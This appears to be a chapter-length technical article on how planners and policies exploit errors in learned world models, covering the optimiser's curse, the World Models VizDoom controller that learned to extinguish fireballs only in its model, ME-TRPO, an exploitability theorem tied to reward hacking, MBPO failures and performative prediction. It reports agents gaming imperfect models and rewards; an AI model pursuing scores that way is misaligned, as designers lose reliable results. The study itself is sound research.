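When He and colleagues let MuZero's search try every action equally, the search reached unfamiliar actions, where the model's errors were larger, and then kept whichever action scored best. Keeping the best scorer tends to favour actions the model overestimates, even when the errors are no larger than usual and average out to zero.

### The best of many noisy predictions

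Suppose a planner compares plans that all have a true value of 0. The model's prediction for each plan has an independent random error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the planner picked a plan at random, the prediction would be right on average. But it picks the plan with the highest prediction, which in this case is the one with the largest positive error.

| Plans compared | Average prediction for the winner | What the winner delivers |
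| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 0 |

The highest prediction among n plans grows roughly like √(2 ln n), slowly but without limit. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimiser's curse in 2006.

The optimism comes entirely from choosing plans by score, and it would disappear if the planner picked a plan at random. Distribution shift can't explain it, because the model's errors would still average zero on a fresh sample of the plans that the planner searches. The Lucas critique differs because people would adjust to a new policy even if the government had picked it at random.

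A planner can overestimate the value of its chosen plan and still choose well. Suppose the plans' true values also vary, with a standard deviation of 1. Of 100 plans, the one with the highest prediction then has a predicted value of about 3.5 and, on average, a true value of half that. This is still much better than a random plan, which averages 0, and the planner couldn't have chosen better from those predictions.

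Searching more plans can make the planner's choice worse when the model is less accurate for some plans than for others. Suppose that one familiar plan is worth 1 and the model predicts it exactly. All the other plans are unfamiliar and worth 0. The model's errors on them have a standard deviation of 1. With one unfamiliar plan to consider, the planner wrongly prefers it 16% of the time. With ten, it picks an unfamiliar plan 82% of the time, and with 100 it almost always does. The average real outcome falls from 0.84 to 0.18 and then to almost 0, while the predicted outcome keeps rising.

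The same arithmetic applies when engineers use a world model to choose among finished robot policies. *PlayWorld* reported a correlation of 0.88 between predicted and real success rates. If each prediction is the true value plus independent, normally distributed noise, the policy with the highest prediction achieves on average 0.88², or 77%, of its predicted lead over the average policy. That shortfall is tolerable for a fixed list of policies, but it is a poor guide to the shortfall for a policy trained inside the model, because training can search far beyond the list.

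A learned world model makes similar errors on similar plans, so a thousand near-copies of one plan offer far fewer than a thousand independent chances of an error in a plan's favour. But scoring a plan again with the same model repeats the same error. The cross-entropy method, which samples new plans near the highest-scoring ones, can therefore settle into a region that the model overrates and keep refining plans there.

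### Gradients and longer plans

A planner that follows gradients can exploit model errors that random search would almost never find. In the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of control tasks, each action of the simulated dog consists of 38 numbers, so a 15-step plan has 570. Suppose each number can range from −1 to 1 and the true return doesn't depend on any of them, but the model's predicted return has a false slope of 0.01 in each, upward in some and downward in others.

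For a random plan these errors mostly cancel, and the typical error is about 0.14. The best of 1,000 random plans gains about 0.45 from them. A gradient planner computes the slope in all 570 directions at once, so it can shift every number in the plan in the direction that wrongly raises the model's predicted score. The errors then add up to 5.7, about 41 times the typical error of a random plan.

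Doubling the plan's length raises the 5.7 to 11.4, but raises the typical error of a random plan only to about 0.19. A longer horizon gives the optimiser more errors to align, in addition to the compounding that happens in any rollout. It also increases the number of possible plans. With two actions to choose from at each step, there are about a thousand ten-step plans and a million twenty-step plans.

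Gradients cause another problem, because training fits a model's predictions but not their slopes. An error of 0.01 × sin(1000a) in the predicted return for an action a never exceeds 0.01, but its slope can reach 10. A planner that follows the gradient may get stuck on a tiny false bump without gaining much predicted return.

*Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) compared planning gradients from a learned model with those from the true simulator on a simple pendulum task. With the simulator, the gradients stayed within a reasonable range as the horizon grew. With the learned model, their variance rose significantly, and for an earlier gradient planner the signal-to-noise ratio fell sharply beyond ten steps. The paper's own planner, which starts from a trained policy's actions, was much less affected.

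### The agent that put out fireballs

The best-known case of model exploitation comes from *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), which used a scenario from VizDoom, a research version of the video game Doom. The player has to dodge fireballs that monsters shoot across a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute), and an average of more than 750 counts as solving the task.

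Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games played by a random policy. They trained one network to compress each frame into 64 numbers, and another to predict the next frame's 64 numbers and whether the player dies. They then trained a small controller with 1,088 parameters entirely inside this model. An evolutionary algorithm tried variations of the controller and favoured those that survived longest.

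In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that kept the model's monsters from shooting in some rollouts. It could also extinguish fireballs by moving in a certain way as they started to form. Neither trick works in the real game. The controller also received the model's hidden state as input, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) also describes the episode.

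To make the model harder to exploit, Ha and Schmidhuber adjusted its temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into each predicted step. They trained a controller at each of five temperatures and tested it in 100 real games. The table gives the mean scores and standard deviations:

| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
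| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random policy | – | 210 ± 108 |

The gap at a temperature of 0.10 arises because the model's monsters never shoot, rather than from extreme exploitation by the controller. With so little randomness, they don't shoot whatever the player does, so almost any controller gets a near-perfect score in the model. The evolutionary algorithm therefore has nothing to select on, and the controller it returns does no better in the real game than a random policy.

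At a temperature of 1, the controller's score in the model is 277 steps higher than its real score, a gap more like what the optimiser's curse would produce. At 1.15, the model is harder than the game, and the controller scores higher in the game than in the model. Its 1,092 steps in the game beat the 820 of the best entry on the public leaderboard. At 1.30, the model is so hard that the controller learns less. Ha and Schmidhuber still needed tests in the real game to find out which temperature worked best.

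*World Models* attributes the exploits mainly to the controller visiting states far from the training data, so poor coverage contributed as well as selection. The training data came from a random policy's games, which contained few of the movements the controller later used. The evolutionary algorithm selected the movements whose outcomes the model got wrong in the controller's favour.

### When predicted and real performance part ways

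*Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization* (Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues, 2018) tracked both predicted and real performance during training. The method repeatedly collects real data, fits a neural network to it and improves the policy using the network's predictions. On a simulated swimming robot, with a single network as the model, predicted performance rose and real performance fell at the end of each round of policy improvement.

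Kurutach and colleagues call this a form of overfitting, but one that regularisation and cross-validation, the usual remedies, can't fix. These help a model generalise to new data from the same distribution, whereas policy optimisation steers towards places where data are scarce. Stopping the optimisation early didn't help enough either, because the check on progress used the same model and so had the same errors.

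Differentiating through many steps of the model assumes that its gradients match those of the real dynamics. A separate experiment tested the role of gradients by replacing this approach with a method that only runs the model forward and compares outcomes. Learning became more stable and the final policies were much better, but the policy could still exploit the model.

Training several networks on the same data helped much more. The networks differed only in their starting weights and the order of their training data, so they tended to disagree where data were scarce. At each imagined step, the software picked a network at random to make the prediction, and policy training stopped once fewer than 70% of the networks predicted an improvement. Performance improved with each increase from one network to five, ten and twenty. Averaging the networks' predictions was less reliable, and on a simulated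 running robot the policy still overfitted. The full method matched model-free algorithms while using about a hundredth as much real data.

Kurutach and colleagues found that measuring real performance was not the best way to decide when to stop optimising the policy. It was too cautious, so the policy explored too little and the next model had poorer data to learn from.

Clavera, Rothfuss and colleagues (2018), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning via Meta-Policy Optimization*, deliberately use a policy's exploitation of model errors to improve the models. They train a policy that can adapt to any one of several models with a single gradient step, then run all the adapted versions in the real environment. Because each version tends to exploit the flaws of its own model, the real data come from the places where the models are wrong, and retraining corrects them faster.

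If an agent can keep collecting data and survive its mistakes, exploiting the model's errors partly corrects them. An agent that must plan from a fixed log discovers an error only when it deploys the plan.

### Reversed rankings

The experiments leave open whether a good enough model could be safe from exploitation. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a precise version of the question. Write J(π) for the real return of policy π and Ĵ(π) for its return in the model. The model is exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

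J(π) > J(π′) and Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π)

so that the real environment ranks them one way and the model the other. Only the order matters. A model that overrates every policy by 50 is not exploitable, because it still ranks them correctly. A model that is never wrong by more than 0.1 is exploitable if it values two policies at 9.9 and 10 when their true values are 10 and 9.9.

A small example shows why reversed pairs are hard to avoid. Suppose a policy has two adjustable probabilities, p and q. Near the current policy, raising p by a small amount x increases the real return by 2x, and raising q by x increases the real return by x. The model swaps these effects, predicting an increase of x for p and 2x for q. It correctly predicts that raising either one helps. But if the agent raises p by 0.01 and lowers q by 0.01, the real return rises by 0.01 while the predicted return falls by 0.01, so the old and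 new policies are a reversed pair.

A change like this exists unless the gradients of J and Ĵ point in the same direction at every policy under consideration. The paper proves that if they do, the model and the real environment rank all policies identically. The proof relies on a policy's value being a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities. The values of such a function in a small region determine its values everywhere, so agreement in that region extends to all policies.

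The result is that a reversed pair always exists under these conditions:

- there are finitely many states and actions;
- the choice of policy affects the return, both in reality and in the model;
- the model doesn't already rank every policy correctly;
- the set of policies contains at least one whose action probabilities can all shift slightly, in any direction, without leaving the set.

The last condition covers the set of all policies that assign fixed action probabilities to each state. It also covers policies within a given margin of the best, and policies that nearly always take the same action in each state. It doesn't cover a planner choosing from a finite list, such as the 27 order sequences in the shop. Despite the paper's title, an imperfect model can avoid the problem if its errors don't change how it ranks the policies. In one of the paper's examples, the model mixes the true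 transition probabilities with pure chance. This misplaces up to 14% of the probability, but the model still ranks the policies correctly.

### The link to reward hacking

This definition of model exploitation adapts one that Joar Skalse and colleagues gave in 2022 for reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward without doing what its designer wanted. They call two reward functions hackable if, in the same environment, the functions rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. In model exploitation, the transition function differs instead of the reward.

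Any case of exploitation can be turned into a case of reward hacking. If π is really better but π′ scores higher in the model, we can define a new reward for each action in each state: how often π′ takes that action there in the real environment minus how often π does, with later steps counting for less. This reward is positive wherever π′ takes an action more often than π. An agent maximising it would prefer π′ to π even with a perfect model of the environment.

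Errors in a transition model can't reproduce every error in a reward function. Suppose a designer wants an agent to press button 1, but the reward function gives points for pressing button 2 instead. The agent presses button 2 forever, which is reward hacking. The correct reward function gives a point for every press of button 1, whatever state follows, so no mistake about transitions could make pressing button 2 look better.

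Reward hacking and the exploitation of model errors also differ mathematically. A policy's return is linear in the rewards, and Skalse and colleagues' proof that reward hacking is inevitable depends on this. The return isn't linear in the transition probabilities, which must also add up to one. The gradient argument only requires the return to be a polynomial, so it covers both problems, and their result follows from it.

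Skalse and colleagues also had a more encouraging result for finite lists of policies. Apart from some degenerate cases, a designer can always find an imperfect reward function that ranks the policies differently from the true one, for instance by treating some as equal, but never reverses a pair. The 2026 paper shows that transition models have no such guarantee, though its counterexample is less worrying than this may suggest. Of its three policies, one earns a reward at every step, one never does, and one earns a reward only in one of two states. No transition model can change their order, so there is neither an imperfect but safe model nor an exploitable one.

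### How far ahead is safe

A reversed pair may involve a trivial difference. The paper therefore also defines ε-exploitability, which requires the real environment to prefer π by more than ε and the model to prefer π′ by more than ε. For this to happen, the model's errors on the two policies must add up to more than 2ε, so at least one of them must exceed ε. Lobel and Parr's tight version of the simulation lemma limits the error on any single policy. Setting that limit equal to ε and solving for the effective horizon gives the safe horizon:

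H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

As in the lemma, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and δ is the largest share of probability that the model misplaces. No pair of policies is ε-exploitable up to this horizon.

With ε = 1, the tolerated reversal is worth one step of full reward, and the formula reduces to 1 + 1/√δ. An error of δ = 0.01 allows an effective horizon of 11. Extending the horizon to 101, about ten times as far, requires reducing the error a hundredfold, to 0.0001.

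That is partly because a loss of one point matters less over a long horizon, when the largest possible return is higher. The requirement is milder if the tolerance is a tenth of the largest possible return:

| Effective horizon | Largest δ allowed, tolerance of 1 | Largest δ allowed, tolerance of a tenth of the largest return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.0011 |
| 333 (Dreamer 4) | 0.000009 | 0.0003 |

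The safe horizon is the best possible guarantee of its kind. In a variant of Lobel and Parr's example, a machine earns 1 at every step until it breaks, and it has two buttons, one safe and one with a 1% risk of breaking it at each press. With γ = 0.99, the safe button is worth 100 and the risky one about 50, but a model that confuses the two (δ = 0.01) reverses these values. A planner using that model would choose the risky button and lose about half the return.

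The formula is hard to apply to the models that robots use, because it depends on the worst-case error δ. For a neural network that outputs a single next state and is always slightly wrong, δ is 1, and with ε = 1 the safe horizon is only two steps. The theorem also applies only to finitely many states, which excludes most such models.

### Does the planner fall for it?

The inevitability theorem shows that some reversed pair exists, but not that a planner will choose the wrong member of the pair or lose much return by doing so. A planner ends up with a policy near the top of the model's ranking, so a reversal between two poor policies does no harm. The theorem does guarantee reversed pairs among policies within any chosen margin of the best. But if that margin is measured in real returns, choosing the worse policy of such a pair can't reduce the return by more than the margin.

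The largest reversal varies widely in size across the paper's examples, all of which have γ = 0.9 and therefore a largest possible return of 10. In one exploitable pair of models, δ is 0.81 and the largest reversal is worth 0.66, against a guaranteed limit of 8.79. In another, δ is smaller, at 0.64, but the largest reversal is worth 4.35, against a guaranteed limit of 8.52. The paper describes small, rare reversals as unlikely to matter for safety.

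Spieler and Behnke tested whether a working planner exploited its model's errors. They added their gradient method to an early version of Dreamer and compared predicted with actual returns on Acrobot Swingup, in which a two-jointed pendulum must swing itself upright. Across three training runs, with ten test episodes each, the differences between predicted and actual returns were quite small. They infer that the policy may not be exploiting the model. They suggest that the short prediction horizon helped, and that replanning at every step may have helped too.

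This test covers only one task, and the paper warns that models of other environments may be less accurate. The agent averaged 147 points out of a possible 1,000, so the test mostly shows that the model didn't predict high returns that the agent then failed to get. The planner also does little search. For each decision, it considers five plans and takes one gradient step on each. This requires 75 calls to the model, whereas the two older planners in the comparison make 120,000.

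Light search isn't always better, however. Spieler and Behnke also ran their planner on trained TD-MPC2 models. Averaged over eight tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, the policy network alone scored 367. Their planner, with 15 model calls per decision, scored 433, and TD-MPC2's usual sampling planner, with 9,216, scored 657. If heavier search mainly found the model's errors, scores should have fallen as the number of calls rose.

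A likely reason is that the sampling planner had also collected the training data. Whenever it chose an overrated plan during training, the real outcome went into the log and the next version of the model could learn from it. The search was also only three steps deep. In a test with different models, Spieler and Behnke found that performance sometimes got worse with more gradient steps or a longer horizon than in training. They think an inaccurate model may be the cause.

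The learned value function can also underestimate values. On a task where a simulated dog has to run, TD-MPC2 overestimated values early in training and underestimated them by the end.

### Failures with a different cause

Training inside a learned model can fail for reasons other than exploitation, as a series of experiments on Model-Based Policy Optimization (MBPO) shows. Janner and colleagues introduced MBPO in 2019, following Sutton's Dyna design. It mixes real experience with short rollouts from a learned model and trains a policy and a value function on the mixture. Without the model's rollouts, MBPO reduces to Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), an ordinary model-free algorithm, so comparing the two shows whether the model helps.

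Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2024) found in *Stealing That Free Lunch* that whether MBPO outperforms SAC depends on the benchmark. MBPO consistently did better than SAC on six OpenAI Gym tasks. But on six of fifteen DeepMind Control Suite tasks, it never improved on a random policy, although the tasks are similar and both benchmarks use the same physics engine. A second Dyna-style algorithm failed in the same way. The rollouts were only one step long, so errors could not compound within them.

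On most of the failing tasks, the value function was far too low or close to zero. If exploitation were the cause, it should have been too high, because the policy would have been optimising for rewards that existed only in the model. The exceptions were the two tasks with a four-legged robot, where values were overestimated and the imagined data made the overestimation worse.

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil then replaced the learned model with the simulator itself, which has no errors to exploit. MBPO now learned something on the tasks where it had failed completely, so the model's errors were part of the problem. They weren't all of it, because on four of the six tasks in this test MBPO still didn't consistently learn faster than SAC.

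MBPO seems to perform poorly partly because it updates its policy and value networks twenty times for every real step, which makes them lose their ability to learn. Periodically resetting these networks, but not the model, let MBPO beat ordinary SAC by a wide margin on both four-legged tasks. These are the tasks with overestimated values, so even there exploitation of the model can't fully explain the poor performance. With the same resets, SAC did better than MBPO on most tasks.

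A year later, *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) traced most of the failures to two ordinary design choices. MBPO trains one network to predict both the reward and the change in state, and adds the two errors together. When the state values are on a much larger scale than the reward, the reward error hardly affects the total. On a task where a simulated humanoid has to stand up, the model predicted rewards near zero even when the real ones were well above zero. Since 95% of the training data came from the model, the value function learned to assign little value to any action.

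The other problem was predicting the change in state instead of the next state itself. This is common practice, but on the humanoid task it made the model's predictions much more uncertain. Putting all the outputs on the same scale and predicting the next state directly let MBPO beat SAC on five of the seven tasks where it had previously failed, though neither change was enough alone. On the other two tasks, with a hopping robot, part of the difficulty came from a contact sensor whose readings jump abruptly, and removing the sensor solved one of the two tasks.

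Barkley and Fridovich-Keil also tried two successors to MBPO on the humanoid task. One filters out uncertain predictions and lowers the reward for those it keeps, and the other rejects predictions above an uncertainty threshold. Both are sensible defences against a policy that exploits overrated states, but neither outperformed a random policy until the researchers repaired the underlying model. Penalising uncertain predictions can't help much when the model already predicts that every state is worth almost nothing.

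## When other people and agents respond to the new policy

The simulated robots in the MBPO experiments act alone, but when a shop, a trader or a self-driving car acts, the result depends partly on what other people do. Those people may behave differently once the policy changes, which is the situation Lucas described.

### Splitting the transition in two

Write h for the history so far, a for the agent's own action, b for everyone else's actions and o for the outcome. The prediction for the agent's action is then an average over what the others might do:

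P(o | h, a) = Σ P(b | h, a) × P(o | h, a, b), summed over the others' possible actions b

The factor P(b | h, a) describes how the others behave, and P(o | h, a, b) describes what happens once everyone has acted, which depends on things like the rules of a game or the physics of a collision. A new policy can change P(b | h, a) without changing the rules or the physics. A world model that takes only the agent's own action as input learns the whole sum, so its predictions average over the others' old behaviour.

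Suppose two shops on the same street sell the same goods. Each shop earns $4 per customer at full price and $3 at a discount. When both charge full price, the first shop gets 40 customers a day and earns $160. If only the first shop discounts, it gets 60 customers and earns $180. If both discount, it gets 42 customers and earns $126.

The owner tries discounts on randomly chosen days. The rival assumes each one is temporary and matches one in ten. A model fitted to this log predicts that a discount earns 0.9 × 180 + 0.1 × 126 = $174.60, so the planner recommends discounting every day. The rival then realises that the low price is permanent and matches it nine days in ten. The owner's earnings fall to 0.1 × 180 + 0.9 × 126 = $131.40, which is less than the shop made at full price.

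The number of customers at each pair of prices never changed. The random discounts prevented confounding, and the owner correctly measured the effect of a one-day discount, but then mistakenly used that measurement to predict the effect of a permanent one.

If the rival reacts to an announcement of permanently lower prices, no log of past prices will contain its response. The same problem arose with the customers who heard that the shop would stock less. Even a rival that reacts only to past prices can be hard to learn about. Suppose it cuts its price after seven discounted days in a row. An owner who discounts one day in ten at random will discount all seven days of a given week about once in ten million weeks.

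*The Importance of Social and Government Learning in Ex Ante Policy Evaluation* (Castañeda and Guerrero, 2019) draws a similar distinction using a fuel tax. Drivers who buy less fuel because it costs more are applying an old decision rule to a new price. The rule itself changes if the tax also changes how they see the world. They may take the tax as a bad sign and save more, or they may start to care more about the environment. Anger at the government may also spread from person to person until it becomes a boycott. Lucas's argument concerns changes in expectations, as when drivers take the tax as a bad sign. The boycott builds slowly and reinforces itself, so a short trial of the tax could miss most of it.

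### Predicting a board game with and without the other players

Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the two factors separately in *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*. Their main test uses Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe. Players write their orders in secret, and all the orders take effect together. The current board and the full set of orders completely determine the next board, so the only uncertainty is what the other players will do.

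The researchers used a rules engine to replay 33,279 online games played without negotiation, and kept the 99.7% that the engine reproduced exactly. The seven-player games supplied 940,000 transitions. A second dataset came from Polymarket, where people bet on future events by trading shares. The researchers built about a million one-hour prediction problems from its 79 million orders in 4,176 markets.

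Each problem came in two versions. In one, the model received the orders of every player or trader. In the other, it received only the orders of the one it was advising. Ni and colleagues prompted two GPT-6 models and fine-tuned two open Qwen3 models on 20,000 examples from each dataset. The table shows how often a prediction got the entire next Diplomacy board right, and how often it correctly said whether a Polymarket price would rise, fall or stay the same:

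| Predictor | Board, all orders known | Board, own orders only | Price, all orders known | Price, own orders only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 65.1% | 20.8% | 65.5% | 60.2% |
| GPT-6-Sol, prompted | 40.5% | 7.5% | 54.6% | 48.5% |
| Assume every known order succeeds | 51.1% | 7.7% | – | – |
| LightGBM, a decision-tree method | – | – | 68.8% | 61.4% |

In the phases where units move and fight, Qwen3-8B's score fell from 30.8% to 1.8% when it wasn't given the other players' orders. More training data mainly helped the models learn the game's rules. When Ni and colleagues increased the smaller Qwen3 model's training set from 20,000 to 320,000 examples, its score in these phases rose from 23.6% to 77.0% when it was given all the orders, but only from 1.6% to 1.9% when it was given only its own. Training Qwen3-8B to predict the other players' orders first and then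 the board raised its overall score from 20.8% to 22.9%. In a separate set of games with negotiation, giving a fine-tuned model the players' messages did not improve its board predictions.

These scores somewhat understate how much the models have learned about the other players' behaviour. Even a perfect model of human players could not predict which of several sensible moves each would choose, and one wrong unit makes the whole predicted board wrong. DipNet, a program that learned to imitate human players from far more games, predicts 45.9% of the other players' individual orders correctly, compared with 30.7% for Qwen3-8B. If each prediction independently had a 45.9% chance of being right, the chance of getting fifteen orders all right would be about one in 100,000. DipNet's higher accuracy shows that the models could learn more about behaviour, but part of the gap between the two versions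 would remain even if they did.

The gap is smaller on Polymarket because the problems often start with a large order from the trader the model is advising, and that order may move the price by itself. In that setting, knowing the other orders improved the smaller Qwen3 model's accuracy by only about one point. The gain was about 22 points when the model had no particular trader to advise and no initial order to use.

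### Effects of moves that nobody made

To test predictions about moves that players never made, Ni and colleagues replaced one player's orders at a time on 504 boards and used the rules engine to find the true result. They kept the other players' recorded orders, which is correct because all players write their orders at the same time.

Some replacements led to the same next board as the original orders. Qwen3-8B still predicted a difference in 59.6% of these cases when given only the player's own orders, and in 29.4% when given everyone's. Without the other players' orders, the model has to infer them, and it may infer different ones for the original and replacement orders. The predicted effect of the replacement then includes the effect of that difference. Confounding is also possible, because a player's recorded orders can be evidence about what an ally was doing.

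Giving the prompted models all the orders did not help. GPT-6-Sol predicted false effects in 40.4% of cases when given only the player's own orders and 83.3% when given everyone's, partly because it often gave different answers to the same prompt.

Ni and colleagues next had DipNet play one country against six other copies of itself. Supply centres are the territories that players compete for, and a game counted as a success if the agent finished ten phases with at least as many as it started with. The policy succeeded from 65.0% of 500 starting positions in the real game, but 82.8% of the time inside the smaller Qwen3 model, which had to predict the opponents' moves. The simulated opponents were probably easier to beat. The optimiser's curse can't explain the gap, because nobody had selected the policy for its score in the model.

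When the researchers replayed the orders from those imagined games in the real game, the success rate was 41.2%. Replaying the orders explains some of the drop, because the agent had to follow orders written for an imagined board instead of reacting to the real one. The rate was 50.8% when DipNet had supplied the opponents' orders inside the model.

The agent sampled several sets of orders and chose the one with the best predicted board. When the opponents' orders were known, sampling more candidates led to more supply centres. With ten candidates, a model trained on 320,000 examples did nearly as well as the rules engine. The same model was almost no help when it was given only the agent's orders. As the number of candidates rose to 32, the predicted gain from the chosen orders kept growing, but the real gain did not.

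The opponents in these games never adapted to the agent. They were controlled by DipNet, which gives the same orders whenever it sees the same board, so P(b | h, a) stayed fixed however the agent played. DipNet's behaviour differed from that of the human players in the training data, but the agent's policy didn't cause that difference. The experiments therefore measure the damage from failing to model other players' behaviour, not any further damage from players adapting to the agent. Ni and colleagues caution that their results may not carry over to human opponents or to programs that learn.

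The faulty model was still useful for training. A policy that imitated 1,000 successful real games succeeded 47.5% of the time, and one that imitated 1,000 imagined games succeeded 43.0% of the time. A policy that imitated both sets succeeded 53.5% of the time, about as often as one that imitated 2,000 real games.

### Simulated economies with forward-looking people

Xu's benchmark, DSGE-Gym, consists of eight simulated economies whose inhabitants look ahead and change their behaviour when the policy changes. The largest is a 230-variable model from the European Central Bank.

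A network receives all the variables for one period, together with the random shocks that will hit in the next, and predicts the next period's variables. The policy rule is not a separate input. Xu trained several kinds of network on data from one rule and tested them under another. Xu then retrained them on the same amount of data, this time generated under many rules and with larger shocks. These are the errors for one of the networks, a Transformer, relative to how much the variables normally vary in the original training data:

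| Policy change | Trained under the old rule | Trained under many rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Government spending is higher and more persistent | 2.91 | 0.30 |
| Unemployment benefits are more generous | 4.23 | 0.15 |
| A carbon tax takes effect | 6.91 | 0.31 |
| Starting a firm becomes cheaper | 15.11 | 0.30 |
| The central bank reacts more strongly to inflation | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| The government stabilises debt and spending more aggressively | 0.28 | 0.18 |
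| Central banks also react to the exchange rate | 0.18 | 0.18 |

People's decision rules can change in all seven cases, but the error is large only in the four where the new policy moves the economy to states outside the training data. For example, the logarithm of government spending has a standard deviation of about 0.023 under the old rule. The new rule raises average spending from 0.20 to 0.25, an increase of almost ten standard deviations on the log scale. The other three policies keep the economy within a narrower range than before, so the training data already includes similar states.

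Poor coverage therefore probably explains most of the large errors. The Transformer's error was only 0.19 when the central bank reacted more strongly to inflation, a standard example of the kind of change Lucas worried about. That is still more than twice the highest error Xu reports under the training policy, 0.08, so changes in behaviour may explain some of the error.

The improvement from training under many rules shows how much Lucas's suggestion of making behaviour depend on the policy can help when data from many regimes are available, as they were here from a simulator. The test rules lay within the training range, so the networks did not have to extrapolate to an unfamiliar regime. Xu proposes a stricter test that leaves whole regimes out of training, but has not yet run it. Xu also has not compared the simulator's data with equally varied data from a source without economic theory,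 which would show whether the improvement depends on the theory or only on the variety of the data.

The benchmark also assumes that the theory is right, because the same simulated economy supplies both the extra training data and the correct answers. A real central bank would rely on the theory most in regimes where it had no data to check the theory against. Xu's published results cover only one-step predictions with known shocks, not the choice of a policy.

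### Retraining on the response

Organisations often handle a changing environment by deploying a model, collecting new data and refitting. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) analyses where this process leads when the deployed model itself causes the change.

Let θ be the model's parameters and D(θ) the distribution of data that results from deploying it. Its performative risk is the average loss on the data it brings about:

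PR(θ) = average of loss(z; θ) for data z drawn from D(θ)

A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest possible performative risk. It is performatively stable if refitting it to D(θ) gives the same θ. A stable model is the best one for the data it produces, but a different model might do even better on the data that it would produce.

Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a biased coin whose bias depends on the prediction. It can be recast as a bank with two equally large groups of borrowers. When everyone pays the same interest rate, 70% of the riskier group and 30% of the safer group default. The bank then sets each group's interest rate according to its predicted risk. Higher interest makes default more likely, so the riskier group's actual default rate rises by 0.2 points for each percentage point its predicted rate is above 50%, and the safer group's falls by 0.2 points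 for each point its predicted rate is below 50%.

The first model predicts that 70% of the riskier group will default. After the bank adjusts its interest rates, 74% of that group default (70 + 0.2 × 20). The bank refits the model, which now predicts 74%, and the default rate rises to 74.8%. Further rounds approach the stable point of 75%, where prediction and outcome agree. The average squared error there is 0.1875.

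The optimal model predicts an 83.3% default rate for the riskier group, of whom 76.7% then default. It is less accurate about the default rate than the stable model, but its average squared error is lower, at 0.1833, because the groups' default rates are further from 50%, which makes individual outcomes easier to predict. The model is "optimal" only in terms of the bank's prediction error, and it pushes more of the riskier borrowers into default than the stable model does.

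Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (curved enough to have one clear minimum) and the data don't respond too strongly to the model. If any one of these conditions is missing, retraining can fail to converge. In the bank example, each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by 0.2.

Traffic forecasts can go wrong when drivers respond to them. Suppose an app predicts a delay of m minutes on a bridge, some drivers avoid the bridge, and the actual delay is 30 − 1.2m minutes. If the first forecast is 10 minutes and each day's delay becomes the next forecast, the following forecasts are 18, 8.4, 19.9, 6.1 and 22.7. The swings keep growing, although a forecast of 13.6 minutes would be correct. If each forecast after the 18 is instead the average of the last two days' delays, the next three are 13.2, 11.3 and 15.3,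 and the forecasts eventually settle at 13.6. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) studies retraining that includes data from earlier deployments and finds that it converges better in theory and in experiments.

Convergence doesn't guarantee a good result, because in general a stable model can be far from optimal, as Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber*. Perdomo and colleagues show that stable and optimal models are close together under certain conditions. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic also develop methods that minimise the performative risk directly when that risk is convex.

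### When the deployed policy changes the environment

Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, extend the idea from predictions to policies. The transition function and the reward now depend on the policy in use, so deploying π creates an environment with transition function P_π and reward r_π. Write V(π, π′) for the value of following π in the environment that π′ creates. An optimal policy maximises V(π, π), which allows for the response. A policy π_S is stable if no other policy does better in the environment that π_S creates:

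V(π_S, π_S) ≥ V(π, π_S) for every policy π

Their example has one state and two actions, A and B. If the policy picks A with probability θ, the reward is 0.5 − εθ for A and 0.5 + εθ for B. With ε = 0.2, always choosing B is stable and gives a reward of 0.5 per step. The optimal policy chooses A a quarter of the time. The reward is then 0.45 for A and 0.55 for B, so the policy averages 0.525 per step.

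A planner that starts from the optimal policy and refits its model will correctly learn that B's reward is 0.55 and A's is 0.45. It will then choose B every time, which will lower B's reward to 0.5. The refitted model was accurate when it was fitted, but it represented B's extra reward as a fixed property of B, although it resulted from sometimes choosing A.

Mandal and colleagues also prove a convergence result for repeated retraining. It describes a policy by its occupancy d, the discounted number of times it visits each state-action pair. The planner maximises reward minus a penalty, (λ/2)Σd², which discourages it from concentrating on a few pairs. If there are S states, and the rewards and transitions change by at most ε_r and ε_p per unit change in occupancy, retraining converges when

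λ > 12 S^1.5 (2ε_r + 5Sε_p) / (1−γ)⁴

The policy that retraining reaches is stable for the objective with the penalty, but only approximately stable for the original rewards. With ten states, γ = 0.9 and both sensitivities at 0.001, the penalty λ has to exceed about 197,000, even though the total discounted reward can't exceed 10 if each reward is at most 1. A penalty that large almost completely outweighs the rewards, so the planner mostly spreads its visits evenly. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so retraining may converge with a much smaller penalty, though this theorem doesn't guarantee it.

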